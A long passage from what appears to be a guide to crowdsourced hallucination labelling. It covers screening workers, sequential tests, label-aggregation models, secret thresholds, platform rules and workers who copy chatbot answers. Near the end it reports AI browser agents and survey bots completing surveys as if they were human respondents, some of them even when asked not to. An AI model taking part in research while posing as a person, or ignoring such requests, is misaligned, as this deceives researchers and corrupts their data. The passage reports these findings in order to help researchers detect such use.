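For *USB*, Krishna, Gupta and colleagues (2023) admitted workers with a test that closely matched the real work, and later dropped most of them. USB is a collection of 1,988 Wikipedia articles for training and testing summarisation programs, with the opening section of each article serving as a summary of the rest. Workers marked the evidence for each summary sentence and deleted whatever the rest of the article did not support. Although people wrote these summaries, deciding what is unsupported is much the same task as labelling hallucinated sentences.

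The test consisted of one complete article, paid $2 and allowed one attempt. The researchers read the work of all 174 workers who took it and approved 28. After 300 annotations in the main task, they checked the work again and found that many of the 28 were doing significantly worse than on the test. They kept only three, who annotated all the remaining articles. Payments for the test alone came to $348, or $116 for each worker kept.

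Only one worker had annotated each article, so the researchers could not find errors by comparing workers. They instead trained language models on the three kept workers' edits to predict which words an annotator would delete. They trained one model on each half of these workers' articles, so that no model scored articles it was trained on. They then selected the 20% or so of all sentences most likely to contain leftover unsupported words, and workers checked these again for $0.30 to $1 per summary. The selection included about 15% of the kept workers' sentences and 45% of the other workers'. This difference matched the researchers' own impression of the work, but a model trained on three people's edits will probably miss any mistake that all three make.

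Other evidence suggests that workers' quality is stable once they have settled into a task. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) studied workers who described and checked images on Mechanical Turk for up to nine months. Among those who completed at least 100 tasks, average accuracy changed by about one percentage point from start to finish. For workers who wrote questions and answers about images, average accuracy on the first five tasks predicted accuracy on the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4 points, compared with 6.9 points when every worker was assumed to be average.

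These findings are compatible with USB's. Hata and colleagues predicted the quality of later work from early paid work (about 70 question-answer pairs), whereas Krishna and colleagues relied on a test. The stable workers had also stayed for at least 100 tasks, which excludes anyone who quit or lost access early. A requester should therefore watch the first real batches most closely. Some monitoring has to continue after that, because the worker whose performance declined in Malon and Zhu's closed rounds had already done well in real work.

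### What to watch in each batch

Scores on alertness checks are the most direct signal, but each batch contains few checks. With four checks, a worker who is 90% accurate fails at least two about 5% of the time, so in a pool of 20 such workers, an average of one per batch will look careless. A guesser can also pass three of the four by luck, as in the earlier bonus example. Bragg, Mausam and Weld (2016) warn in *Optimal Testing for Crowd Workers* that workers who learn to recognise the checks can write programs that answer them correctly and everything else at random.

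Working time is easy to record, but experienced workers can be fast enough to look careless. Hata and colleagues' workers cut the time they took to check an answer from 4.5 seconds to under 3.4 without becoming less accurate, so a limit based on newcomers' speed would eventually flag good workers. Malon and Zhu compared four summaries of each article, and anyone who labelled several summaries of the same article could work faster after the first. A careless worker can also leave the page open and wait. Time is more useful in combination with checks. Bragg and colleagues describe an earlier project that removed workers who scored below 85% on checks or answered three or more questions in under three seconds each, and using both rules worked better than either alone.

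Checking the share of sentences a worker marks as errors quickly identifies someone who always clicks "no error". Smaller differences mean little because the share depends on which sentences the worker gets. If 20% of sentences are hallucinated, a perfect worker who labels 50 of them will usually mark between 5 and 15. The share also varies with the source of the summaries. In Malon and Zhu's results, 25% to 36% of labels reported an error, depending on the generation method and article collection. A guesser who marks a random fifth of the sentences would have a normal share.

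Judging workers by their agreement with co-workers can make the only correct worker look wrong, since two careless co-workers can outvote her. Malon and Zhu calculated false positives and false negatives separately, which helps distinguish a worker who marks too many sentences from one who misses errors. The worker they removed disagreed often and worked too fast. Together, these signals are stronger evidence than either alone, because they have different innocent explanations. When only one signal looks bad, the requester can compare ten of the worker's labels with the source before deciding.

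### A sequential test

A requester who reviews check scores after every batch needs a rule for deciding when there is enough evidence. The statistician Abraham Wald published a suitable method in 1945. It keeps a running total of the evidence and stops as soon as the total crosses a threshold.

Suppose careful workers pass 90% of checks and careless ones pass 50%. A failure is five times as likely from a careless worker (0.5 / 0.1), so it adds ln 5 = 1.61 to the evidence of carelessness. A pass adds ln(0.5 / 0.9), which is −0.59. If the requester accepts a 5% risk of each kind of mistake, the removal line is ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94, and a worker is cleared at −2.94. One worker's record might look like this:

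| Check | Result | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | −0.59 |
| 2 | Fail | 1.02 |
| 3 | Pass | 0.43 |
| 4 | Fail | 2.04 |
| 5 | Fail | 3.65: remove |

Failing the first two checks brings a worker's total to 3.22, which is already enough. Only 1% of careful workers would fail both, compared with 25% of careless ones. Clearing a worker takes longer, at least six passes in a row, because a careless worker passes half the checks by guessing.

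Because the total moves in jumps, the actual error rates are below 5%. The test removes about 3% of careful workers and clears about 3.5% of careless ones. It needs six or seven checks on average for a careless worker and eight or nine for a careful one, while a fixed-length test would need about 16 for similar error rates. Workers between the two types would be removed more often than careful ones, including nearly a quarter of those who are 80% accurate.

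A worker who has been cleared can still begin to rush. If the total were never reset, 30 passes would bring it to about −17.6, and she could then fail a dozen checks in a row without being caught. The requester can prevent this by resetting the total to zero whenever it falls below zero. With this rule, a worker who starts guessing crosses the removal line after five or six checks on average.

Hata and colleagues used a gentler rule, based on the share of the last 30 checks a worker answered correctly. With a pass mark of 70%, a 90%-accurate worker who starts guessing would need about 18 checks to fall below it, or almost 350 questions at their rate of three checks in 58. But the faster rule also produces false alarms. With resetting, it flags a careful worker about once every 90 checks. A careful worker who labels 250 summaries, with one check for every four, would have nearly an even chance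 of being removed. In a long campaign, a flag should therefore lead to more checks or a review of the worker's labels, with removal only if these confirm the problem.

Bragg and colleagues developed a program that decides after each answer whether to give the worker a test question, give them real work or dismiss them. It assumes that workers are either skilled or unskilled, may lapse into guessing and may leave at any time. In simulations, it tested new workers first and then inserted a test question about every six questions, adding more after a worker failed one.

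The researchers also tried the program on three sets of Mechanical Turk answers in which workers had matched names to Wikipedia entries. They compared it with a seven-question entry test that dismissed workers who made more than one mistake. The program raised the accuracy of the collected labels by 3.3, 0.9 and 1.2 percentage points, but it collected fewer labels for the same budget, less than half as many in the third set. The researchers had to shuffle each worker's answers because they did not know the original order, so these results cannot show how well the program catches a worker whose accuracy drops after admission.

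### Weighting workers without known answers

Statistical models can also estimate reliability from the labels alone. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, introduced the best-known one for errors in patients' medical records. Suppose five workers label ten sentences, of which the first three are hallucinated:

| Workers | Sentences 1–3 | Sentences 4–10 |
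|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | Error | No error |
| Cal, Dee and Eve | No error | No error |

Cal, Dee and Eve click "no error" every time, so the majority label is wrong on all three hallucinated sentences. Dawid and Skene's method repeats two steps.

1. **Estimate the workers.** Start with the share of votes, which gives each of sentences 1–3 a 40% chance of being an error and the others 0%. That makes 1.2 expected errors in ten sentences, or 12%. Ann marked all 1.2 expected errors, and also 1.8 of the 8.8 expected correct sentences, or 20.5%. Ben's figures are the same. The other three never mark anything.
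2. **Estimate the sentences.** If sentence 1 is an error, the chance of seeing these five labels is 1, because Ann and Ben always mark errors and the others never do. If it is correct, the chance is 0.205 × 0.205 = 0.042. The probability of an error is therefore 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.88 × 0.042), or about 77%.

Repeating both steps raises it to 97%, and further rounds bring it close to 100%. Cal, Dee and Eve lose all influence because their answers are the same whether or not a sentence is hallucinated. But if the requester began with the majority labels, there would be no errors to learn from and the estimates would never change.

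MACE, the program that Zhang and colleagues used as a filter, is based on a simpler assumption. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, assume that a worker either tries, and is then always right, or doesn't try and picks a label by habit. The program estimates how often each worker tries and what her habit is. Suppose it starts by assuming that all five workers try half the time and otherwise choose at random. It first gives sentence 1 a 25% chance of being an error, since only two of the five marked it. But a habit of clicking "no error" would explain everything Cal, Dee and Eve did, while no habit explains why Ann and Ben chose the same three sentences, so the estimate rises to 35%, 51%, 73% and 91% in the next four rounds. The actual program uses 100 random starting points and keeps the result that best explains the labels.

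Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on older crowdsourced data with expert labels. In the task most like hallucination labelling, workers judged whether one sentence followed from another. MACE labelled 93% of items correctly, compared with 90% for the majority label. Its accuracy rose to at least 95% when it left out the 10% of items with the least certain labels. MACE was one percentage point more accurate than the majority label in a second task, and no more accurate in a third, where nearly all workers were right.

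### When careless workers agree

These models treat agreement as evidence, so they need at least two careful workers who agree. If Ann were the only careful worker among the five, Dawid and Skene's method would initially give each hallucinated sentence a 20% probability of being hallucinated, and running more rounds would not change that estimate.

The method does worse when careless workers share a shortcut. Suppose Cal, Dee and Eve mark the three longest sentences, 8 to 10, as hallucinated without reading them. After one round, the method gives these correct sentences a 92% chance of being hallucinated and the three hallucinated ones only 10%. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that the model assumes workers' errors are independent given the true label. A shared shortcut violates this assumption, as does a misread instruction or a subtle hallucination that most careful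 readers miss.

The models also need many labels. Dawid and Skene's model estimates two numbers per worker when there are two possible labels, but it would have to estimate 30 with Malon and Zhu's six answers ("no error" and five reasons). *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) reports that the full model often overfits small datasets. A version with one accuracy figure per worker is safer for these, but it cannot distinguish workers who mark too many errors from those who miss errors. Bragg and colleagues add that such methods are too slow for a quick filter, since they need many labels from each worker and many workers per item.

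Known answers help with both problems. MACE can treat the answers to the alertness checks as known, and Hovy and colleagues found that even a few improved its accuracy. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used Dawid and Skene's method to combine labels from two language models, starting it from 400 items labelled by people. For summaries with three labels per sentence, these statistical models are best used to supplement the checks.

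### What to do with a removed worker's labels

The simplest way to handle a removed worker's labels is to discard them all, as Malon and Zhu did. But if the worker became careless late, many of the earlier labels may be good. With one check in every five items, about one guesser in eight gets through 20 items without failing a check, as calculated earlier for rushing. A requester who wants to keep the worker's earlier labels should therefore also discard at least the 20 before the first failed check.

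A requester who discards labels for disagreeing with the others also has no obvious stopping point. Hovy and colleagues point out that repeatedly removing the worker who agrees least keeps improving agreement until only one worker is left.

When one of a sentence's three labels is removed, the other two may disagree. Suppose the remaining workers are each right 90% of the time and err independently. They are both right on 81% of sentences, both wrong on 1%, and disagree on the other 18%. The table shows the effect on 100 sentences, 20 of them hallucinated.

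| Labels and rule | Hallucinated sentences found | Correct sentences marked | Total marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labels, majority | 97.2% | 2.8% | 21.7 |
| Two labels, ties count as "no error" | 81% | 1% | 17 |
| Two labels, ties count as errors | 99% | 19% | 35 |
| Two labels, ties settled by coin | 90% | 10% | 26 |
| Two labels, third worker settles ties | 97.2% | 2.8% | 21.7 |

The rule for ties can double the measured number of errors. If more of one program's summaries lost a label than other programs' did, the rule could also distort how that program compares with the others. Malon and Zhu avoided ties in their main results by averaging all the individual labels for each program instead of counting majority labels.

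Replacement labels solve the problem, and they are needed only where the remaining two workers disagree, because a third label cannot change the majority anywhere else. Of 100 four-sentence summaries, about 55 would have at least one split, so relabeling only those at $1.20 each would cost about $66 instead of $120. It could cost less if the new worker judged only the disputed sentences, though she would still have to read the article. *Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing* (2017) extends this idea with a version of Wald's test for deciding when to stop collecting labels and which worker to ask next.

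Down-weighting keeps the bad worker's labels but gives them less influence. If a worker is right with probability p whether or not the sentence is hallucinated, the appropriate weight is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 2.20 for 90% accuracy, 0.41 for 60% and zero for guessing. A 60%-accurate worker therefore can't outvote a 90%-accurate one, but can break a tie between two of them. Breaking ties this way gives 91.8% accuracy, compared with 90% for a coin toss and 97.2% for replacing the bad worker with a third good one. Down-weighting makes sense when there is no money left for replacement labels, provided that the bad worker's labels are better than guesses.

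Krishna and colleagues had only one label per item, so discarding the weaker workers' annotations would have left those items unlabelled. They kept these annotations and had the most doubtful sentences checked again.

### Paying for discarded work

Whether to use a label and whether to pay for it are separate decisions. Mistakes in sequential testing matter more for pay than for data. If 90% of workers are careful, the test above wrongly removes 2.7% of all workers and correctly removes 9.7%, so more than one in five of those removed are careful. Refusing to pay them would also damage their record on the site.

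A requester can afford to pay a careless worker until the test detects her. If every fifth summary is a check, six or seven checks require about 32 summaries, which cost $39 at Malon and Zhu's rate. But paying careless workers also keeps rushing profitable, so a requester should limit how many summaries newcomers can label before their first checks are scored. With a limit of ten, a careless newcomer could collect at most $12 before the first review.

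Hata and colleagues automatically rejected a batch if the worker's score on the last 30 checks was too low, but still paid for it if she got all three checks in that batch right. A worker whose score had dropped could therefore get paid and raise it again by being careful, while a guesser would pass all three checks only one time in eight. On Prolific, which restricts rejections, it is simpler to pay for everything already submitted, stop inviting the worker and reject work only in clear cases, such as a long article and its summary labelled in five seconds.

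## Keeping thresholds secret or telling workers

A requester who removes workers for low scores has to decide how much to tell them about the scoring. Malon and Zhu keep their exact thresholds secret "to encourage good behavior by Turks."

### Four possible secrets

A requester can hide four things: that the work contains checks, which items are checks, the pass mark, and the worker's current score.

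| Information | Use to a worker who wants to rush | Use to an honest worker |
|---|---|---|
| Checks exist | Very little | She knows that wrong answers can cost her the work |
| Which items are checks | She can read only those | After answering, she can learn from a mistake or report a wrong answer key |
| Pass mark | She can work out how many items to skip | She can judge whether the job is worth taking |
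| Current score | She can ease off whenever it is comfortably high | She can notice a misread rule before it costs her the job |

Malon and Zhu's paper gives the pass mark for the entry test, the number of checks and the kinds of evidence used to judge workers. It leaves out four numbers that the workers weren't told either: the share of checks a worker had to pass, the speed limit, and the permitted rates of false positives and false negatives.

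It is unclear whether the workers knew about the checks, because the published labelling instructions do not mention checks or removal. A secret pass mark can motivate only people who know it exists, and most workers in the open round were careless. The campaign therefore provides no evidence that secrecy encouraged good behaviour.

### The case for secrecy

Suppose a worker passes 90% of checks when she reads carefully and 50% when she guesses. If she reads a share f of the items and guesses the rest, she passes 50% + 40% × f of the checks on average. If she knows the threshold is 60%, she needs to read only a quarter of the items. With a threshold of 80%, she needs to read three quarters.

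A worker who does just enough to pass the checks is equally inaccurate on the real items, since she can't tell them apart. If three workers all do the minimum to meet a 60% threshold, and their errors are independent, their majority label is right only 65% of the time. With an 80% threshold, it is right 90% of the time.

This is risky for her because passing depends partly on luck. With 20 checks and a 60% mark, reading a quarter of the items gives her only a 60% chance of passing, and she would have to read 60% of them for a 95% chance. With 100 checks, reading about 43% would give her the same 95% chance, which illustrates the drift towards the pass mark in Liu and colleagues' bonus model. With 20 checks and an 80% mark, she can skip almost nothing, because even someone who reads everything has only a 96% chance of passing. Publishing a low mark therefore does much more harm than publishing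 a high one.

Now suppose she doesn't know the threshold and thinks it equally likely to be anywhere between 50% and 90%. Ignoring luck, reading a quarter of the items gives her a 25% chance of staying, and reading half gives her a 50% chance. Reading more items always improves her chances, so she can't safely stop before reading them all.

Whether she makes the effort depends on what staying is worth to her. Suppose an open round has 100 summaries, and reading them carefully would take her extra time worth $60. The table shows how much a worker who cares only about money would read.

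| Value of a place in later rounds | Mark known to be 60% | Mark known to be 80% | Secret mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | A quarter | Nothing | Nothing |
| $50 | A quarter | Three quarters | Nothing |
| $80 | A quarter | Three quarters | Everything |

When the threshold is secret, each summary a worker reads costs her 60 cents and raises her chance of keeping her place by one percentage point. Reading is worthwhile only if the place is worth more than $60 to her, in which case she should read every summary. Secrecy therefore suits a requester with plenty of future work to offer, and can backfire for one without it.

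Secrecy also lets the requester be lenient. A published mark of 90% would get just as much care from the worker in the last row, but with 20 checks it would remove about a third of workers who are 90% accurate. With a secret mark, the requester can remove only workers who score below 70% while everyone prepares for a stricter one. This advantage probably fades as workers with mediocre scores notice that they are still getting work.

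Real workers follow such arithmetic only loosely. In the proofreading experiment by Ho and colleagues, a low published target worked about as well as a high one. Some vagueness seems to have helped, since workers did better when the target was stated as a percentage of an unknown total than as the equivalent number of errors.

The case for secrecy is stronger for speed limits, because workers told Huang and colleagues that they often did other things until a minimum time had passed. A worker who knows about Malon and Zhu's limits on disagreement with the majority can also benefit from guessing what the others will answer.

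### What economists say about vague incentives

Economists have found the same all-or-nothing pattern in other settings. Lazear (2006) compares exams with speed traps in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*. Suppose the police can watch one mile of a ten-mile road and the fine is $100. If drivers don't know which mile, speeding costs them $10 a mile on average. A driver who gains $5 a mile by speeding will slow down everywhere, while one who gains $20 will speed everywhere. If the police announce the location, both will slow down there and speed on the other nine miles.

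Lazear concludes that examiners should announce exactly what a test requires when students find learning hard, and that a vaguer standard works better for more able students. Announcing that the checks covered only names and numbers might get careless workers to verify those. But unlike a school, which has to teach its weaker students, a requester can replace workers who take care only over the announced part. For most labelling work, this is a reason to hide which items are checks.

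*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) studies a worker with two tasks who alone knows which she finds easier. If she knows what each task pays, she puts too much effort into the easier one. The employer can respond by choosing at random between two pay rules and telling her which one applies only after she has finished.

In summary labelling, the two tasks could be finding planted errors and leaving correct sentences unmarked. One rule might pay $1.50 for each planted error found and 50 cents for each correct sentence left unmarked, and the other might reverse the amounts. A worker who gets ten planted errors and four correct sentences right earns either $17 or $11. One who gets seven of each right earns $14 under both rules. Both average $14, so a worker who dislikes risk will prefer to balance her effort.

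Workers need higher pay to accept the extra risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that vagueness isn't worth the higher pay if the employer already knows which task the worker prefers, if the worker hardly minds risk, or if the employer has little need for balanced effort. They also find that vagueness beats every transparent scheme of the same simple kind if the worker has only a slight preference between the tasks, or if she strongly dislikes risk and the employer can measure performance accurately, which is hard to do with a handful of checks.

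This model gives little support to secret pass marks. The worker knows both pay rules and the odds of each, but not which one was chosen. Ederer and colleagues set aside more complex transparent schemes because these can be hard to design and hard for workers to understand. A labelling requester can use a simple transparent scheme by publishing one pass mark for planted errors and another for correct sentences.

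### The cost to honest workers

An honest worker who doesn't know the pass mark can't judge her risk of removal. If she is 80% accurate, she has a 9% chance of removal when the requester requires at least 14 correct checks out of 20, and a 59% chance when the requester requires at least 17. She might sensibly take the first job and refuse the second, but she can't tell them apart if the pass mark is secret.

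Some good workers will refuse both. Huang and colleagues found that workers avoided requesters who communicated poorly or had low approval rates. Workers ranked clear instructions second only to pay among the things that make a requester seem reasonable and reliable. In the same survey, 73% said that bonuses increased their effort, but some added that this depended on trusting the requester to pay. A bonus with a secret pass mark requires even more trust, because a worker who doesn't receive it can't tell whether she failed or the requester broke the promise.

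Workers who stay may play safe in ways that make the labels less accurate. A worker who suspects that most checks are planted errors does best to mark every doubtful sentence as hallucinated. She has no way of knowing whether the requester also counts wrongly marked sentences.

Secrecy also prevents a worker from contesting a mistake. Suppose she is 90% accurate, the pass mark is 17 out of 20 checks, and the answer key is wrong for one of them. Her risk of removal rises from 13% to 28%. If nobody tells her which checks she failed, the wrong answer may stay in the key and count against the next careful worker too. A secret pass mark that is too high can also go unnoticed for longer, because the workers it removes don't know what to complain about.

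Workers especially resent unexplained refusals to pay. Huang and colleagues' respondents objected to automatic rejections and to rejections without a reason. Huynh, Bigham and Eskenazi (2021), in *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs*, describe requesters who rejected work in bulk when the results disappointed them, which lowered the approval rates of good and bad workers alike. The requesters were partly to blame, since some tasks were missing instructions or were impossible to do.

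Edelman, Moss and Rosenzweig, writing for CloudResearch, recommend stating the criteria for acceptable work in both the task description and the task itself, with a concrete example. They also suggest explaining each rejection and, where possible, letting the worker try again. *Rationale and Study Checklist for Ethical Rejection of Participants*, an essay by a researcher and two directors of ethics boards, proposes a checklist meant to protect workers while letting researchers reject poor work.

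This advice applies most directly to decisions about pay. Malon and Zhu used their secret thresholds to decide who could join or remain in the closed rounds, and they don't mention refusing to pay anyone. Losing access to later work is a smaller harm than losing money already earned, so a requester has more freedom to be vague about the thresholds for access.

### What Prolific allows

On Prolific, a researcher can't use a secret accuracy threshold to withhold base pay. Under Prolific's *Who should I reject?*, a score below "an arbitrary threshold" is not a valid reason for rejection. The researcher may leave the worker's answers out of the analysis but still has to pay for them.

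Prolific's *Why do you need checks in your study?* allows researchers to withhold base pay for failed attention checks, but it accepts only two kinds. One tells participants exactly which answer to choose. The other asks whether they agree with an absurd statement, such as a claim to swim across the Atlantic to work every day. In a study of five minutes or more, a participant must fail at least two checks before base pay can be withheld. An old summary with a known label is neither kind of check, so a worker who mislabels one could lose a bonus or an invitation to the next batch, but not her base pay.

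Researchers can never reject participants for failing a test of whether they understood the instructions. These tests must come at the start, and participants must be able to reread the instructions and must get at least two attempts. Honest people can fail even the permitted attention checks. Prolific's *Failed attention checks* warns that people often skip text that seems unnecessary, especially when a check looks very similar to the questions around it.

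Prolific's published speed limit is so lenient that it may catch nobody. A researcher can reject a submission for speed only if its completion time was at least three standard deviations below the average. If a batch takes 40 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 15 minutes, the limit is minus five minutes, so no submission can be rejected for speed.

Researchers must give a reason for each rejection, and a worker can dispute it with Prolific. If she wins, she gets paid and the rejection no longer counts against her. If she loses, the decision is final unless she has new evidence, which is hard to find if she doesn't know what she got wrong. A researcher who wants to exceed the default limit on rejections because workers failed checks must also send Prolific a screenshot of those checks.

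### Showing workers some of the checks

Hettiachchi and colleagues tested a much more open approach in their experiment, in which workers drew boxes around faces in photographs. Some photographs were checks, but workers couldn't tell which until they had submitted their boxes. They then saw the correct boxes beside their own, a score, and the number of faces they had missed. The researchers call such checks visible gold.

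The researchers tried three schedules for the checks, each with the warning of exclusion. The first put all the checks at the start, and the second made one photograph in five a check throughout. The third began with frequent checks and gradually reduced them to one in 20. The final version, with its bonuses and blocking, built on the third schedule.

| Version | Score out of 100 | Seconds per photograph |
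|---|---|---|
| No checks | 73.7 | 183 |
| Checks at the start | 75.5 | 166 |
| One photograph in five | 75.5 | 168 |
| Frequent, then fewer | 75.7 | 177 |
| Final version | 79.3 | 168 |

All three schedules improved the boxes by about two points. With checks only at the start, quality declined as workers went on, just as it did without checks. It held steady when the checks continued.

It is less clear that workers tried harder. They spent less time on each photograph than workers without checks, so the feedback may simply have taught them what the researchers wanted. Many also left after a few tasks, and if these were mostly careless workers, the average would have risen without anyone improving. But the final version helped most on photographs with many faces, where workers are most tempted to stop early, and this suggests extra effort.

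No version used hidden checks, so the experiment can't show whether visible checks work better. The workers also came from a pool of more than 8,000 who had already qualified for this kind of task, and a less selected crowd might respond differently. In earlier research cited by Hettiachchi and colleagues, training workers with check questions improved performance by 5% across four other kinds of task, including judging the sentiment of texts.

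In summary labelling, visible checks would probably help most when workers have misread the rules. A worker who accepts the unsupported first name in "Bob Jones" would learn at once that it counts as an error, and she could object if the answer key were wrong. A hidden check would lower her score and leave her to repeat the mistake. However, workers can sometimes recognise repeated check items, so a requester who reveals the answers needs a steady supply of new items.

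### Rules in between

Publishing the pass mark while hiding the check items lets workers judge their risk without showing them which items to skip. The mark must then be high enough that workers have to read nearly everything to pass. A mark of 16 correct answers out of 20 is high enough for workers who are 90% accurate when they read, but it removes 37% of those who are 80% accurate. A requester who wants to keep these less accurate workers has more reason to keep the mark secret.

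A warning before removal protects honest workers whether or not the threshold is public. Hettiachchi and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Le and colleagues told workers when their accuracy was too low and asked them to reread the instructions before blocking them. Suppose a requester requires at least seven correct answers on ten checks. Removing everyone who falls short would exclude 12% of workers who are 80% accurate. If the requester warns them first and removes only those who fall short again on the next ten checks, the figure drops to 1.5%.

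The warning also lets more guessers through, 31% instead of 17% if they ignore it. With one check in every five items, each guesser who fails the first time submits another 40 real labels before the second decision. The requester can hold back those labels until then, so the main cost is the pay. A warning is probably worth it if recruiting each worker costs $43 or more.

A requester can also keep the thresholds secret during the work and publish them afterwards. Malon and Zhu's high agreement came partly from excluding workers who disagreed, and another team can't repeat that selection without the thresholds. Their released data omits worker IDs to preserve anonymity, so readers can't reconstruct each worker's record either. Random codes in place of the IDs would have allowed this without identifying anyone. Publication might help workers whom the requester wants to hire again, but the requester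 can change the thresholds for the next project.

A requester who keeps thresholds secret can also adjust them after seeing the results. Malon and Zhu compared their own method with others, and they kept applying their criteria to the batches that counted towards the results. Nothing suggests that they moved the thresholds to favour their method, but readers cannot check. A requester can remove this doubt by leaving a dated copy of the thresholds with a third party before the first batch and publishing them with the results.

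## Workers who use language models, and labelling with machine help

A pass mark, whether secret or public, makes workers read the article and summary only if they can't reach it any other way. Workers can now give both texts to a chatbot, copy its answers and pass attention checks. Two language models passed the hotel check that most of Schmidtová and colleagues' workers failed.

A worker who uses a chatbot has little reason to fear removal. If the chatbot is 90% accurate, she counts as a careful worker under the sequential test described earlier and passes about 97% of the time. If she is paid $1 per summary and spends a minute on each, she earns $60 an hour for as long as there is work.

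A worker who copies a chatbot's labels may be more accurate than one who guesses, but her labels are no longer independent of those of other workers who use the same chatbot. If three workers copy a chatbot that is 88% accurate, they agree almost perfectly, but their majority label is right only 88% of the time, not the 96% that independent errors would give. With three workers per sentence, if a third of all workers use the same chatbot, at least two of the three labels come from it for about 26% of sentences, compared with about 2% if 8% of workers use it.

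The label may also come from a model related to the one under study. A model that invented a detail may well fail to flag the same detail when asked to check it. The problem is worse when researchers use the labels to test error-detecting software. Suppose workers copied their labels from detector A, which is 88% accurate. Detector A would then appear to be 100% accurate. Detector B is 92% accurate, but if its errors are independent of A's, it would match the labels only 82% of the time and look much worse than A.

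### How many workers use models

Veselovsky and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, report two field experiments on Prolific. In the first, 161 workers summarised scientific abstracts without any instruction about language models. The researchers trained a program to distinguish between summaries written before such models existed and summaries by ChatGPT and GPT-4. It estimated that 33% to 35% of the workers' summaries were machine-written, depending on how the researchers converted its scores into a total. Although the program had no information about copying and pasting, it classified as machine-written 55% of the summaries whose writers had copied or pasted text and 9% of the others.

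The second experiment randomly assigned 720 workers to different combinations of requests and obstacles. When workers received neither, an estimated 27.6% of the summaries were machine-written. Asking workers directly not to use models and showing them the abstract as an image lowered this to 15.9%. Merely asking them to use their own words made no significant difference. When workers were asked afterwards whether they had used ChatGPT, only 11 of the 31 whose submissions showed near-certain signs of it admitted it.

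These figures are probably too high for labelling, because the researchers chose summarising as a task that is laborious for people and easy for a model. The experiments also predate ChatGPT's ability to read images, which was added while the researchers were writing up the results.

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) has newer figures, from July and August 2025. The researchers gave workers a five-minute survey about drones and recorded what the workers typed, copied and pasted. They suspected a worker of using a model if the worker copied survey text and pasted in a longer passage from elsewhere, pasted something into every open question, or admitted using one. By these signs, 8% of 50 Prolific workers and 83.7% of 49 Mechanical Turk workers used a model. Because the sample was small, the true figure for Prolific could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%.

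Counting everyone who copies or pastes gives much higher numbers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. Xu and Malkin don't treat a single copy or paste as evidence of language model use, since people also copy text to look up a word.

In another Prolific group of 50, Xu and Malkin asked workers to agree not to use AI, and none were suspected of using it. The drop from four workers to none could easily be chance, but the request takes almost no effort. They also tried blocking copy and paste, but only on Mechanical Turk. At least 27.5% of workers there still seemed to use a model, and as a side effect of the block, 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

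None of these experiments involved labelling, where workers mostly choose answers, but Xu and Malkin's survey included one multiple-choice question to test whether workers had understood a paragraph. Three leading chatbots answered it correctly, but only 67.4% of the suspected model users did, compared with 90.9% of the others. The researchers think that many of these workers used a model for the writing and clicked through the rest carelessly. If so, ordinary alertness checks would still catch them. But 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, so the result may not apply to workers elsewhere.

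Requiring a written reason for each label slows down workers who guess, as in the QAGS campaign, but it may also give workers a motive to use a chatbot. A fluent explanation is therefore no longer good evidence that the worker has read the article.

A requester can look for copied labels directly by using check sentences that popular chatbots get wrong and careful readers get right. Suppose a chatbot user fails 90% of these checks and a careful worker fails 10%. Each failure then adds ln 9 = 2.20 to the running total in the sequential test, so two failures in a row would flag the worker. Experts have to spend time finding such sentences, which become rarer as models improve.

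### Automated respondents

A program can also complete a task without human involvement. Westwood built one that answers surveys and described it in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2025. In the abstract, reprinted in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), he concludes that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a human. According to *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a 2026 review, such programs can now pass nearly all conventional quality checks.

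Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than operating undetected on a site like Prolific. Platforms check identities and devices, track each participant's behaviour over time, and look for unusual patterns across many submissions. A program would have to get past all of these checks repeatedly, which Westwood did not test. One author works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and PNAS rejected the reply. The distinction between fake accounts and real people still matters to a requester, because defences against fake accounts don't stop a real person from using a chatbot.

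Available measurements suggest that automated respondents were still rare in early 2026. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study whose detection tool flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. In a trial, the tool had recognised all 125 surveys completed by AI programs and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Westwood pointed out that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and that outsiders can't test the tool.

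The flagged answers were mostly poor, whereas chatbots given the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure. The researchers therefore suspect that the flagged answers came from older scripted bots, which ordinary checks can catch. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites another study in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video check, while AI programs passed it in 17% of runs.

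A plain request not to use AI may work better on browser agents, which are programs that operate web pages by themselves, than on people. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three commercial agents to fill in their survey. Claude's agent finished 17 of 30 attempts without the request and none with it, while Perplexity's finished 21 without it and seven with it. Gemini's agent refused every time, with or without the request.

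### Machine labels shown to every worker

Some requesters provide machine help themselves. Lee and colleagues did so for UniSumEval because workers tend to agree less when source texts are long, and theirs averaged about 2,100 words. They had nine language models summarise texts from nine subject areas. For each area, they kept 25 texts for which an automatic check had found a hallucination in at least one summary. This gave them 2,025 summaries with 8,133 sentences, and three workers judged each sentence.

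The workers saw three kinds of help. A program highlighted the 30% of source sentences most similar to the summary sentence. A language model's label said whether the summary sentence was factually correct, and a one-sentence reason explained the label. Workers could agree or disagree with it. The researchers also ran versions with less help and compared Krippendorff's alpha:

| Help shown to workers | Krippendorff's alpha |
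|---|---|
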